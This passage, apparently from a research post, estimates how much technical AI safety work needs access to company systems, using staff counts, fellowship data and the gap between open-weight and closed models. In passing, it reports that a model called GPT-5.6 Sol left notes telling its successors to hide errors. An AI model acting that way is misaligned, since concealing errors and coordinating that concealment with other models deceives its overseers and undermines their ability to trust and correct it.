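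The company figures look much too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a separate estimate for Bloomberg. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her total as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff. Around 200 of them are at OpenAI, 13 times the other count's figure for that company. The two counts probably define safety work differently, and hers may include people who do no alignment research, such as staff who handle product misuse.

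A headcount of volunteers overstates how much they add. If the 309 SPAR mentees of autumn 2025 each worked 12.5 hours a week for 13 weeks, together they worked about as many hours as 26 full-time people do in a year.

Only a few outside evaluators are known to work inside the companies. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. If the METR, Transluce and Goodfire teams at OpenAI also have six people each, the total is 30.

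### A range for the work that rules force inside

These counts give a rough range for the share of technical safety work that has to happen on a company's or government's own systems. For the low end, suppose the smaller company count of 90 people is right and half of them need unreleased models or internal records, since company researchers also study public models. If only 12 outside evaluators need the same access, the total is 57 people out of 620, or about 9%.

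The high estimate assumes that all of Olson's 373 people and Meta's five need internal material. Adding 30 outside evaluators and all of the government researchers brings the total to about 460 people out of a field of roughly 910, or about 50%.

The true figure is probably in the lower half of this range. Both calculations leave out academics who do not call their work AI safety, and hardly any of them have access to unreleased models. If there were 300 of them, including them would lower the high end to about 38%. Company safety teams also probably include people who do not need internal material all the time.

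Using a company's systems does not always require being in its building. An employee might open an unreleased model on a company laptop at home, though the companies' rules on this do not seem to be public. If the companies and governments let all their safety staff work from home, the share required to work on site could be as low as 2%, mostly embedded evaluators. The range for physical presence is therefore even wider, from about 2% to 50%.

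### Work done on site for other reasons

More people probably work on site by choice, or because their employer prefers it, than because of secrecy. The clearest example is MATS, where six of the 98 scholars were remote and presented their work in online sessions, while the other 92 or so apparently attended in person. Four of the six remote projects seem to have needed only public models and two needed open-weight ones, much like the rest of the cohort. Nothing in the posters suggests that the in-person scholars came for restricted material.

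They had other good reasons to come. A scholar who shares an office with a mentor can ask a quick question without arranging a call. Some work also needs equipment that has to be used in person. One SPAR project tries to work out what a model is writing from the radio signals, power use or sounds of the chip that runs it, so somebody has to be near the chip. Pay and computing power may also attract people, though a programme could provide both remotely.

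The head count doesn't include where people work. Many of the 480 or so technical staff at universities, non-profits and small companies presumably use an office, but that isn't evidence that their work is confidential. Attributing all office work to secrecy would greatly overstate how much secrecy closes the field. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because someone who cannot afford to move to Berkeley might be helped by a salaried remote fellowship but not by looser NDAs.

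### What open-weight models give back

Some questions that only companies can study at first become open to everyone within months. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. On this index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

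The average lag of four months between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability is shorter than SPAR's spring 2026 round, which took five months from the opening of applications to the end of the projects. A mentor who wanted to study a new closed model when applications opened could, on average, expect a comparable open-weight model before the round finished.

The gap may be larger than this. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for. It suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though it calls its data imperfect. If the same applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months and the mentor would have to wait for the next round. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at between three and seven months since the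 Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It also warns that such tests run models in simple setups rather than in the coding products that companies train them to use.

The figure also compares open-weight models only with closed models that companies have released. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders are further behind the newest models than the figure shows.

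Models with similar scores can also behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol left notes telling its successors to hide errors. An open-weight model that scores as well may never do this, because its developer trained it differently. A researcher who downloads that model can study its abilities and look for the same behaviour, but may not find it.

A four-month delay is too long for some work. An evaluator who wants to influence whether a company releases a model, for example, has to test it before the release. The delay matters much less to someone developing a method for reading a network's internal activity, because the method should still be useful on next year's models.

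### What outsiders still can't study

Open-weight releases do little for the study of training runs, because developers usually keep the training data and most of the partly trained versions. Outsiders can train small models, as Deep Ignorance did to test the filtering of hazardous text. But they cannot afford to repeat a leading company's largest run, so they would miss any problem that appears only at that size.

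Downloading a model also doesn't show how a company uses AI internally. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) checks part of an Anthropic risk report. METR used a version of the report with five passages that the public cannot read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review shows that outsiders can do some of this work off site, from documents, but they need the company's cooperation to get each one.

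If companies let more evaluators in, the share of safety work done on site may rise even as secrecy does less damage. For example, Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI will check claims that outsiders could not check before. This raises the on-site share, but volunteers lose nothing, because the work was not being done outside OpenAI. A rising share would be bad only if companies stopped sharing things they used to share, or if projects that needed only public models moved on site.

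### What would narrow the range

Companies could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing how many people work on alignment, how many of them need unreleased models and whether they may use those models at home. None of this would help a competitor much. Without this information, researchers could count how many of the companies' published safety papers used internal models, although that would miss unpublished work.

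A better head count would be based on asking each organisation where its people work, and would include academics who never use the words "AI safety". Leaving those academics out makes company work look like a larger share of the field than it is.

The work that outsiders never do for lack of access is harder to measure, because nobody advertises a project that cannot go ahead. Programmes could ask mentors which project they would have offered if they had access to a company's models and records, and what they offered instead. SPAR's mentors already fill in a description of every project, so adding this question would take almost no effort. Evaluators could also publish the requests that companies turned down, as Transluce has promised to do. Mentors might exaggerate what better access would let them do, and evaluators see only the companies that let them in, but the two sources together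 would give the first real count of the missing work.
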